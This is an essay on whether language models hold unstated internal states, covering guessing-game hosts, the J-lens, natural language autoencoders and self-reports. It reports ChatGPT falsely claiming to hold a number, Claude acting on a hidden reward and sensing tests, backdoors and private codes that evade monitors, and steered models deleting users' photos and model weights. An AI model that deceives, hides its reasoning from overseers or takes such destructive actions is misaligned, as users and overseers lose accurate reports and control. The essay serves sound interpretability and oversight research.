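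Suppose the host of a guessing game has not chosen a number, but scores each guess against a new one drawn at random from those that still fit its earlier answers. This host never contradicts itself, and in simulations players needed 5.92 guesses on average to beat it, the same as against an honest host. No single game can expose it, and neither can a benchmark such as *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), which checks the answers in Twenty Questions for logical consistency. Forking the dialogue, or continuing it several times from the same point, can expose the host. If several numbers still fit at that point, it will usually reveal different ones in different branches.

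On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five number-guessing games with ChatGPT Voice. In every game, ChatGPT claimed to have a number but contradicted its earlier answers, first doing so between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility. The program guessed 73685, and ChatGPT replied that two digits were in the right place. When the player gave up and asked for the number, ChatGPT invented one in four of the games, each time contradicting at least four of its earlier answers. In the other game, it said that it had forgotten the number.

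Five games on one account, on one day and in one language (Turkish), are a very small sample. A host that does have a number can also contradict itself by scoring guesses wrongly, and Kocakir and Ugurdag note that this kind of scoring is difficult for models. Their conclusion that no number existed therefore depends partly on how the product works. By default, a voice session gives the model no private place to store a number, although OpenAI has not documented whether ChatGPT Voice retains hidden reasoning between turns. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* reports a similar failure in a game like Twenty Questions, where the model's unstated target shifted from turn to turn.

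### Concepts held in mind while copying text

Experiments with the J-lens show that, despite these failures, a model can represent something it has not written. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers and sometimes placed "lemon" near the top. In the final layers, the list switched to "edly", the rest of the word.

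They also told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At "ook", the J-lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successive depths. Neither number appeared in the instruction or the sentence. In a third task, the model silently counted the characters in lines of text. At the end of a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty" along with nearby numbers such as 39 and 41.

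Across many trials, the target concept almost never ranked first when the model had no instruction about it. When the model was told to think about the concept, it ranked first in a substantial fraction of trials, generally more often in larger models. When the model was told to ignore the concept, the rate fell between those two. "Don't think about X" suppressed the concept less well than "ignore X". A model that has followed an instruction to ignore oranges could therefore be wrong if it reports that oranges are not on its mind.

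Mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. The words "citrus fruits" may therefore explain the appearance of "orange" better than any control the model has over its activations. "Seven" is better evidence of control, because the model had to calculate it. The forum post *internal state control is a general property of llms* extends Lindsey's earlier version of the copying test to 14 open-weight models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. It uses a stricter baseline, comparing the activation of the target concept with that of unrelated concepts such as "umbrella", and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

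In the fruit and arithmetic tasks, a trial counted as a success if the target ranked first at any layer and token position. This does not show that the model held the concept continuously, because it can attend to the instruction again at every new token and recompute the content. For 3² − 2 this makes no difference, because the answer is always seven. For "think of a fruit", recomputing preserves the choice only if the model arrives at the same fruit each time. A hangman host that relies on the conversation alone has the same problem, over a longer text and with the user's guesses in between.

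### Hidden text, stored activations and vectors fed back

Hidden reasoning can allow a model to make the choice that the theorem excludes. The software samples this text token by token, so a model can write "GALAXY" in one game and "JUNGLE" in another after the same request, without the user seeing either. The choice lasts only as long as the text stays in the context. A reply in the forum thread *there is no one there* compares a model whose reasoning has been deleted to a person reading a transcript of the previous day. In the transcript, the person says they have come up with a number, but they no longer remember which.

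Deleting a model's reasoning between turns is a design decision, and some AI companies have changed it. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that newer Claude models keep earlier reasoning by default, and that OpenAI lets developers carry it forward. Keeping the reasoning helps only if the model writes the secret in it. In the hangman demonstration, ChatGPT announced a word without showing any reasoning.

Stored activations make less difference. While a model runs, the software saves the vectors that attention needs from earlier positions in the key-value cache, to avoid computing them again. Kocakir and Ugurdag point out that the tokens and the model's weights completely determine these vectors, and infer that a decision the model never wrote as tokens leaves no trace in the hardware. This is true of a random decision. But if the opening message reliably makes the model lean towards "planet", the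 cache can contain that lean, and later positions can use it. Deleting the cache and processing the same text again would restore the lean.

*whack a mole with a broken hammer*, another forum post, gives a small example of such unwritten content. It uses a probe fitted to a small model's activations to read a running state that never appeared in the transcript. The probe was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a prediction from the transcript alone and 20% for always guessing the most common state. If the events in the transcript determine the state, the probe's advantage over the transcript-only prediction reflects computation the model had already done on the text, not private information.

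Some newer architectures let a model compute more before it writes a token. A looped transformer, also described as having recurrent depth, runs some of its layers several times at the same position. Other designs feed a vector back into the bottom of the network instead of a token, so the information passed back isn't limited to a single token. Neither change by itself gives the model a private choice, because without a random draw the same text still produces the same vectors. To make a private choice, the system would also need to introduce randomness and keep the result for later turns.

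Researchers have the parts for such a system. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) cites work on reasoning with latent diffusion and normalizing flows, two techniques that can draw vectors at random. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) introduces HybridAgent, which alternates between text and vector steps and keeps both in its cache across turns. If HybridAgent samples hidden text before a vector step, the vector can depend on that sample and could preserve a random choice of word that no token spelled out. An observer might still detect the choice, because HybridAgent can also render its vector steps as readable pseudo-text.

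Researchers are still studying looped models, as in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026), and one may already be in wide use. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI used the technique in part of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the design as a rumour and questions whether looping hides reasoning at all. Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the report. Pachocki wrote that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which suggests that the model still has to write out much of its reasoning. The safety researchers who objected mainly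 worried about losing the ability to monitor that reasoning. Extra depth could make it easier for a hangman host to work out the same word at every turn, but it would not preserve a random choice from one turn to the next.

### When "I have one in mind" is true

A model's statement that it is thinking of something is true if information it can still use determines a single item and its later answers depend on that item. A word in retained hidden reasoning qualifies if the model consults it. The word used by a host that always picks "planet" also qualifies, even though the host never chose between alternatives. In the sport experiment, swapping soccer and rugby in the model's internal state changed its answer, so the model had something in mind that affected its answer. However, a narrow preference for soccer would justify only "I'm leaning towards soccer".

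When a model says it is thinking of something and the user takes this as a report of a choice, the statement is false if nothing has fixed an item. One way to check is to restart the conversation many times from just after the announcement and ask for the secret each time. If the answers vary, the text had not fixed an item, and only retained private content could have. Kocakir and Ugurdag regard ChatGPT's claim to have a number as a false statement about its own state, even if unintentional. They suggest that an assistant with nowhere to keep a secret should admit this before the first guess and offer to be the guesser.

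One could object that the announcement is part of the game, like an actor's line, and reports nothing. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds used Twenty Questions to illustrate why a chatbot resembles many possible characters at once, none of which it has settled on. ChatGPT, when challenged over hangman, called its announcement "role-play". If both sides understand the announcement this way, it does not report the model's state, so the lack of a word does not make it false. In the diagnosis exercise, however, the trainee relies on there being one illness behind the answers, so the claim to have selected one is an assertion and can be false.

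The sentence is also not a report of an internal state if the model did not produce it. In their test, Huang and colleagues wrote the reply "I've thought of an integer between 1 and 10" themselves and inserted it into the conversation as the model's turn. No state of the model led to those words, so they could not be a report of one, even if the model's activations happened to favour seven.

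## Translating activations into words, and what is lost

A hangman host can keep its whole secret in one written word. An activation can hold far more than a word can carry, and a simple count shows by how much. Suppose a model's vectors have 4,096 numbers, which the software stores at 16 bits each. One activation then takes up

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits. A 100-token description therefore carries at most 1,700 bits, which is 2.6% of the vector's size. Matching the vector bit for bit would take nearly 3,900 tokens, or several pages of text, for one layer at one position.

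The figures of 17 bits per token and 65,536 bits per activation are both upper bounds. A token carries 17 bits only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, and in readable English the preceding words rule out most of them. The activation also contains much less information than its storage allows, because the context determines it completely. There are about 2 to the power of 1,700 possible 100-token prompts, so there can be at most that many different activations at the end of one. A 100-token description could therefore identify the activation perfectly by quoting the prompt, and anyone with a copy of the model could run it on the quotation to recover all 65,536 bits. Bits only measure how many states a message can distinguish, so this description could be perfect by that measure and still teach a reader nothing about what the model had computed.

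The same arithmetic gives a general account of ineffability, the property of being hard to put into words. Ji and colleagues developed this account for human experience in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*. They equate a state's richness with the amount of information in it, and its ineffability with the amount lost on the way to a report. For a state X and a message M, the loss is

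H(X | M) = H(X) − I(X; M)

where H(X) is the information in the state and I(X; M) is the part that the message conveys. If a state has 1,024 equally likely values (10 bits) and a word places it in one of eight equal groups (3 bits), 7 bits are lost. Ineffability in this sense comes in degrees, and almost any report of a rich state involves some. It also depends on the listener. Ji and colleagues argue that people communicate their experiences better when their minds work alike. The formula itself doesn't require experience, so it applies to activations too.

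Lost information matters only if the user asked about it. Someone who wants to know whether a model leans towards soccer or tennis needs one bit, and a short answer can supply it while omitting thousands of others. The difficulty is getting the right bits into the text.

### Systems that write text from a vector

The simplest method needs no training. A researcher saves an activation from one run, writes a second prompt with a placeholder in it, and replaces the placeholder's vector with the saved one. The model then continues the text as though it had read a word with the saved vector's meaning. Chen et al. and Ghandeharioun et al. both used such templates. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that ordinary models can interpret these vectors to some extent, but that fine-tuning makes them much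 better at it.

An activation oracle is a model that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, illustrate the idea with a model fine-tuned to play Taboo, which has to make the user guess the word "tree" without saying it. From that model's activations, the oracle identified both the secret word and the goal of the game. The saved activation h enters the oracle at a placeholder, where it changes the existing vector r to

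r + ‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖

This rescales h to the length of r, then adds it. The training questions have known answers and ask, for example, about a hidden system prompt or the words just before or after the activation.

Oracles learn from cases that researchers can already label, and the wording of a question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question raised or lowered scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

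A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, needs neither questions nor labelled answers. It consists of two models, both adapted from the target model, which is the one under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word, inside a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only that text and produces a vector ĥ, its estimate of the original activation h. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

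loss = E‖h − ĥ‖²

Both vectors are first rescaled to length one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

This loss doesn't require readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added two safeguards. The first was a warm start, for which they gave Claude Opus 4.5 truncated passages and asked which features a language model would need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. Without this step, some early runs ended in garbled text even as their reconstructions improved.

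The other safeguard is a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. It measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities p have moved from the probabilities q that it had after the warm start. In simplified form, the verbalizer's reward is

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² − β · Σ p log(p / q)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A private code that only the reconstructor could read would move p far from q, and so would cost the verbalizer some of its reward.

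Researchers measure the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (error of the NLA) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start alone typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. This is a large share of the vector's variance to recover from under 500 tokens, but a component's share of the variance does not measure its importance. In the sport experiment, 6–7% of a concept vector's variance accounted for nearly all of its influence on what the model named. The 20–40% of variance that an NLA fails to recover could therefore include whatever determines the model's behaviour.

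### What the text can reveal

To find out whether NLA text has any bearing on what a model does next, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to rhyme planning. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's text for the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this text, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one result from the other:

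Δ = reconstruction(edited text) − reconstruction(original text)

They then steered the model with Δ at the line break. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the NLA read the layer where earlier work had found the plan.

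Since the edited text contained "mouse", Δ may simply have promoted that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula rewarding even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered with the difference at a single token of the system prompt. This increased odd answers more than steering with a random vector did, although the edit had not inserted any number. The model's tendency to give even numbers is fragile and did not appear when the researchers used Anthropic's public interface.

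NLA text can also contain information that a model fails to give when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of bloggers, the historical period of book excerpts and the native language of people writing in English. They tried 32 phrasings of each question, and with almost all of them the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of four to eight activations than when it read the document.

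The clues about the writers must have been in the document, because the activations came from it and Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. But the activations apparently encoded inferences about the writers that Qwen3-8B did not use in its direct answers. The verbalizer may have added some inferences too, since it is a full language model and can draw conclusions from the information in a vector.

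### Identifying a state without describing it

A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to locate the activation. Šekrst and Geld object that this does not make the text a true description. They imagine an explanation in which an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about those words to find the activation, in which case deleting the claim about bad news would not change the reconstruction score. Adding a false claim, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only if it moved the reconstructed activation.

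*How robust are natural language autoencoders* comes close to demonstrating that an NLA can reconstruct activations well even when its descriptions are false. It compares two NLAs trained on Qwen2.5-7B, one with normal summaries for the warm start and one with summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After full training, the normal NLA had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.70 and the other had 0.68, although a judge model rated 99.3% of the second NLA's claims implausible given the original text. Few of the normal NLA's claims were plausible either, and the share fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. The NLA for Opus 4.6 was more accurate, with the text supporting 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details, but its FVE was lower, at 0.61.

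This is partly because the false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An NLA trained only on the closing paragraph of normal summaries, which describes the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Most of the score can therefore come from the part of the description least useful to a reader, who can look up the final token in the transcript.

In another run, the researchers ended every summary with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because text that never varies takes up space without helping to distinguish one activation from another. This training removes uninformative text, but it can leave false text that the reconstructor can use.

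Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee what a person will learn by taking a verbalizer's words at face value. For example, if a verbalizer swapped "tennis" and "soccer" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before using the text, every reconstruction would stay the same, but a human reader would get the sport wrong every time.

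Existing NLAs don't appear to depend much on such private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the text, shuffled its points and translated it into French, and each change reduced the FVE only slightly. Denamganaï found some private convention in an NLA for Gemma-3-12B but none in one for Qwen2.5-7B, and neither NLA helped readers much to tell true accounts from false ones.

To measure this, Denamganaï wrote a short true account of each conversation, along with false versions that altered one or two claims, and had a judge model rank them. A score of 0% matches the judge's performance with NLA text from unrelated conversations, and 100% is a perfect ranking. The judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma with NLA text from the right conversation, compared with 92–100% with the transcript. It was much better at using NLA text to work out which conversation an account belonged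 to, scoring 58–74% for Qwen. As one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument, the text identified a state well but was a poor guide to what was true of it.

These accounts described the conversation, so a reader could check them without an NLA. Denamganaï also tested whether an NLA could reveal something the transcript does not show, that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the model again without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA text never mentioned the hint, and judges could infer little about its influence from the text.

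Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, and neither longer training nor changes to the NLA's design improved the results. They suggest the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe counts against this explanation for the two models it covered, because their activations contained the information but the text did not.

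Bazzani and Mossing also found that after the first 100 training steps, the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about the methods a model used to solve mathematics problems silently, even though reconstruction, which the training rewarded, continued to improve. Reading a single layer loses further information. When they injected a concept at layer 12, the NLA named it more reliably from the activation at layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on.

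### Independent checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their loss does not require descriptions to be true. They treat NLA text as a source of hypotheses, give more weight to recurring themes than to single details, and test important findings by other means. In one case, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA text suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this.

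In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The NLA text indicated that the model had represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

They also deleted individual claims from NLA descriptions and measured the damage to the reconstruction. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, so the score is somewhat connected to truth. Šekrst and Geld reply that deleting false claims related to the topic also did more damage than deleting unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the right vector. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test doesn't cover claims about the model's reasons.

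Claims about a model's beliefs are the hardest to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLA text indicated Claude thought it was being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations that users had made available for training. The researchers then steered the model towards and away from the idea of being tested, and separately made the test prompts more realistic. The NLA measure of test awareness generally rose or fell as expected, even where the model wrote nothing about being tested.

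Šekrst and Geld agree that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they point out that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes. The steering result weakens this alternative explanation somewhat, because the steering direction came from prompts stating that the model was being tested. The result shows that NLA text changes when researchers insert that idea, but not that the idea is present in an unsteered model. There is good support for the claim that the model represents something typical of tests, but it is still an interpretation to say that the model believes it is being tested.

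Šekrst and Geld recommend separating the words that identify a state from claims about what the state does, and testing those claims by editing and steering, as in the rabbit experiment. This would help with claims that predict behaviour, but it would be less useful for a hidden aim that the model acts on only in rare circumstances, because the researcher would have to know which behaviour to look for.

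Bazzani and Mossing changed the training by adding a judge that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones for the last 50 steps. This made the generated text considerably more accurate. Using the judge throughout training had made it vague. The judge can check only claims that the original text confirms or contradicts, so it doesn't directly protect against false claims about the model's reasoning.

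Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, change the target of the reconstruction. A reconstructor that outputs a single vector would give the same score to two descriptions that fit different sets of activations with the same average. Their Flow-NLA instead models the whole range of activations compatible with a description, which limited the growth of confabulation during training.

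### Whose report it is

The verbalizer writes an NLA's output, not the target model, though Anthropic's announcement of NLAs as a way of turning Claude's thoughts into text makes the output sound like Claude's own report. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, but it receives training that the target does not, and it reads a stored vector after the target has produced it. Retraining the verbalizer changes the text without changing the target. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* used false summaries for the warm start, and nearly everything the verbalizer then wrote about Qwen2.5-7B was implausible, even though Qwen2.5-7B itself had not changed.

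Šekrst and Geld describe the result as an outside interpretation written as a first-person account. They hold that a self-report is evidence about a state only if the state caused the report and the report is about the state. An NLA meets the first condition, because the activation leads to the text. Reconstructing the activation from the text does not establish that the text is about the activation. The verbalizer also learned how to talk about internal states from another model's summaries.

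A separate reporter has advantages for oversight. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that asking the target a follow-up question depends on the target answering honestly, and allows it to draw new conclusions from the whole conversation. The verbalizer works from only one activation and is rewarded for how fully its text encodes that activation, so the text might be accurate even if the target would deceive.

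However, an NLA cannot replace asking a model directly when testing whether the model can report its own states. An accurate NLA description shows that a system trained for this task can put the state into words. The target model may still be unable to, as Qwen3-8B's direct answers about writers suggest.

Patching an activation into an unmodified copy of the model comes closer to self-report, because the same weights produce and interpret it. But a researcher still chooses the activation and puts it where the model will process it as a word, whereas in an ordinary self-report the model has to retrieve the state through its own attention. Some definitions of introspection also exclude direct translation of a state into words, even when the model does it unaided.

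### States that have no single word

The J-lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. The lens lists "prompt" and "injection" separately, so the reader has to recognise that they belong together. A more abstract concept might be spread over so many tokens that none ranks high.

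Gurnee and colleagues also derive vectors for longer phrases, but suspect that better methods are possible. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a different method, which collects candidate phrases using the source text and a clue to the first token, computes a direction for each, and compares these directions with the activation. This can find "prompt injection" as a unit if the phrase is among the candidates, but a concept that nobody has named would not be among them.

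These limits come from the instruments, but Gurnee and colleagues propose that a model's workspace, the set of representations it can report and reason with, is itself organised mainly around words. This may be because a language model can act only by producing tokens, so a format close to its vocabulary needs little translation before use. It may also be because most of the model's input is text. People take in sensations and act with their bodies, which may be why human thought includes images and intended movements as well as words.

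The J-lens alone cannot show whether the workspace is made of words, because it is built from word directions and would find words either way. Swapping independently obtained concept vectors gives better evidence, but the swaps tested only what the model named, and word directions have their greatest advantage on that task. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the workspace may include more than the J-space.

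On their account, a language model that can also generate images could develop a visual component in its workspace. Testing this prediction would require finding representations that the model uses flexibly in reasoning but that don't correspond to any word or short phrase.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow took word vectors from language models, rotated them to fit the coordinates of other networks, and used them to steer those networks. This changed the object in an image generator's picture. In image classifiers that had never received any text, it raised the score of the matching class. So directions that correspond to words can exist in a network that has no language. This does not confirm or refute the prediction, because Murphy and Brostow looked only for directions that match words or named classes and would have missed purely visual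 ones.

A model can also fail to report a state even though a word for it exists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Such a model may be unable to state its trigger, even when other techniques can detect it. The trigger may be an ordinary phrase, so the model has the words for it but lacks a connection between the stored information and its answers.

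Models sometimes say they lack a word for what they are describing. In a published conversation from December 2025, a user discussed AI consciousness with Claude Opus 4.5 for more than four hours, then asked how the conversation's approaching end felt. Claude first called it a kind of "preemptive loss", and added that beneath this was "something I don't have a word for". When the user pressed for more, Claude considered sadness, peace and loneliness, explained why it rejected each, and suggested "terminal clarity", "finite presence" and "the weight of now".

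The user argues that the state existed before any question about it, because Claude had already volunteered that it "felt something" on writing the last line of a story. But that remark was part of Claude's answer when the user asked it to say honestly whether it had stored or thought about the conversation. The user also considers Claude's descriptions too specific to its own situation to be confabulation. But Claude could have drawn those details from hours of discussion about memory, time and AI, and people's accounts of experiences beyond words are common in training text. Claude said that it had been "sitting with" the feeling since the user asked. A model does no processing while it waits for a message, so this could refer at most to reading the question and any reasoning it wrote before replying.

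The transcript shows that Claude can produce a detailed account of failing to find a word, including why it rejected the nearest candidates. It cannot show that an internal state guided those rejections, because nobody measured or altered Claude's activations. It also doesn't show that language is inadequate. Claude offered several phrases, and we can't judge how well they fit without an independent measurement of the state.

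"I don't have a word for it" also conveys very little by itself, because it is compatible with almost any state, or with none. The words Claude rejects are more informative, since "not sadness" and "not peace" exclude something. To test these rejections, researchers could restart the conversation many times from just before the answer and check whether Claude rejects the same words for the same reasons. The conversation could produce that consistency without any such state, so they would also need to steer the model towards sadness or calm at the earlier positions. If Claude still rejected the same words for the same reasons whatever the researchers changed, the rejections would not be reports of the states they had altered.

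## States that affect behaviour but are not reported

A model specially trained to have a backdoor may act on its trigger without being able to name the trigger. Ordinary models show similar gaps between acting and reporting when they write in Spanish or break a line at the right width.

### Writing Spanish and answering "French"

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the same information to write in a language as to name it. They gave the model prose passages whose language was obvious but never stated, with several tasks for each. At the tokens of the question, they swapped the J-lens vector for the passage's language with the vector for another language. In one example, the swap replaced Spanish with French.

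| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

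Across eight passages, the answers to the first four tasks followed the swap on essentially every trial, while the answers to the last two hardly changed. The language's name appeared in the J-lens about equally often in every task, so its appearance could not be used to tell whether the model was using it.

After the researchers swap the J-space label, the model names the language as French but continues the passage in Spanish. Its wrong answer is still grounded, because the swap changed it. But a different internal state keeps the model writing in Spanish. A report can therefore depend on one internal state and be wrong about another that governs the behaviour.

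The swap covered only the question, so the passage kept its original activations. The model could have used those activations both to continue in Spanish and to name the language. But it followed the swapped label when naming the language, so the two tasks seem to rely on different information.

### Counting characters without the count in the J-space

To break lines at a consistent width, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages with regular line breaks and asked it to continue the text, state the line length, or give the first letter of that number when written as a word.

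In one passage, the model wrapped its continuation at about the right column, but the J-lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared at 20 token positions and the model answered "46". When they asked for the first letter, numbers appeared at more positions, although the answer was "F".

They then swapped the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The stated length changed from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but the line still broke in the same place. The results were similar across 11 passages. Without the swap, the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial.

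The unchanged line break is weak evidence by itself, because a swap changes almost nothing if neither number is active. J-lens vectors for numbers can also be unreliable. In a separate experiment on simple number relations, none of 48 swaps at normal strength produced the intended answer, compared with 42 of 48 for facts about countries. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model either computes with small numbers outside the J-space or represents them along directions that the J-lens vectors miss.

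If the J-lens misses some representations of numbers, it could also have missed the count the model uses to break lines. But the same vectors changed the answers to both questions about line length. The model therefore seems to break lines using a different representation of the count from the one it reports.

Another experiment supports this distinction without relying on the J-lens alone. The researchers fitted a probe for verb tense and removed its J-space component. A past-tense sentence raised the probe's score by six standard deviations, while the word "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking.

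Gurnee and colleagues compare these cases to blindsight, in which people with damage to part of the visual field can guess where an object is without reporting that they see it. Dehaene and Naccache add that visual illusions can distort what people say they see without distorting their movements. They think the J-space has a similar limitation, but consider the evidence incomplete. The line-length case differs from blindsight in that asking the model for the length is enough to bring the count into the J-space, where the model can report it.

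### A direction for pain

Other states may go unreported even when someone asks about them. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) looks for a direction in a model's activations that represents pain, defined broadly as an aversive state associated with avoidance and with disruption of normal reasoning or behaviour. The paper leaves open whether a model could feel anything.

They wrote 200 sentences. Half described physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain, and the other half described something that shares one property with pain but isn't pain, such as fear or a bodily sensation that doesn't hurt. They added "I feel:" after each sentence and recorded the activation at the colon. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two halves, as in Martorell and Bianchi's happiness probe.

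To exclude unrelated differences, they removed the directions in which the control sentences varied most, up to half of the total variance. They repeated this for 25 open-weight models. On sentences held out from the calculation, a random pain sentence scored higher than a random control sentence at least 91% of the time in every model.

The label "pain" fits this direction only approximately. Sentences about painless injuries scored well below pain sentences on it, but above the other controls. The direction also overlaps moderately with directions for sadness and numbness, and it promotes words such as "shame", "guilt" and "worthless" as well as "hurt" and "pain".

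Fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models were given a choice of two buttons. With this direction added to their activations, they deleted the user's photographs, another model's weights or their own weights in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% without it. They did this even when the button offered nothing in return. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore think the direction mainly disrupts the models' avoidance of harm, and consider it less likely that the models were seeking relief.

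### Asking models about the injected direction

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) examined whether models can report that this direction is active. Ferrara's earlier paper, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), found that eight open-weight models could not tell better than chance whether someone had altered their processing, even though their activations contained that information.

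The pain experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. Ferrara also ran the Qwen models with adapters (small sets of additional weights) that Tagliabue and colleagues had trained to stop the models denying that they have feelings. Ferrara added the pain direction at every token while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer. In a new turn, Ferrara then asked the model whether anything had changed and offered five options: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing.

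Three controls help to interpret the answers.

- Sham runs add no vector, which shows how often a model names pain by default.
- Random directions show whether any disturbance of the same size leads to the same report.
- A text-only condition gives the model its altered answer without the vector. If the answer contains "I am worthless", the model could infer distress just by reading it.

A random vector of the same length might disturb the model less than the pain direction does. To prevent this, Ferrara rescaled the random vectors until they changed the next-token probabilities by the same amount, to within 3%. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the normal probabilities p and the steered probabilities q:

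JS = ½ Σ p log(p / m) + ½ Σ q log(q / m), where m = (p + q) / 2

It is zero when steering changes nothing, and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

The text-only condition matters most for testing privileged access, which is information a model has about its own state that a reader of the text lacks. Only correct answers that can't be worked out from the text could show that a model has such access.

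For the smaller models, Ferrara tested pain, sadness and fear in three configurations (Llama, and Qwen with and without its adapter), with three wordings of the question and four injection strengths. Each of the 108 conditions had 120 pairs of reports, with one report in each pair made with the vector and the other from the text alone. In 106 conditions, there was no pair in which the model named the emotion with the vector but not from the text alone.

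Finding no such pairs in 120 does not prove that the true rate is zero. The highest rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)¹²⁰ = 0.05

so p is about 2.5%. The remaining two conditions had one such pair each, and their limit is 3.9%. Pain itself went unnamed in 35 of its 36 conditions. In the other, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials with the vector and 3 of 120 from the text alone.

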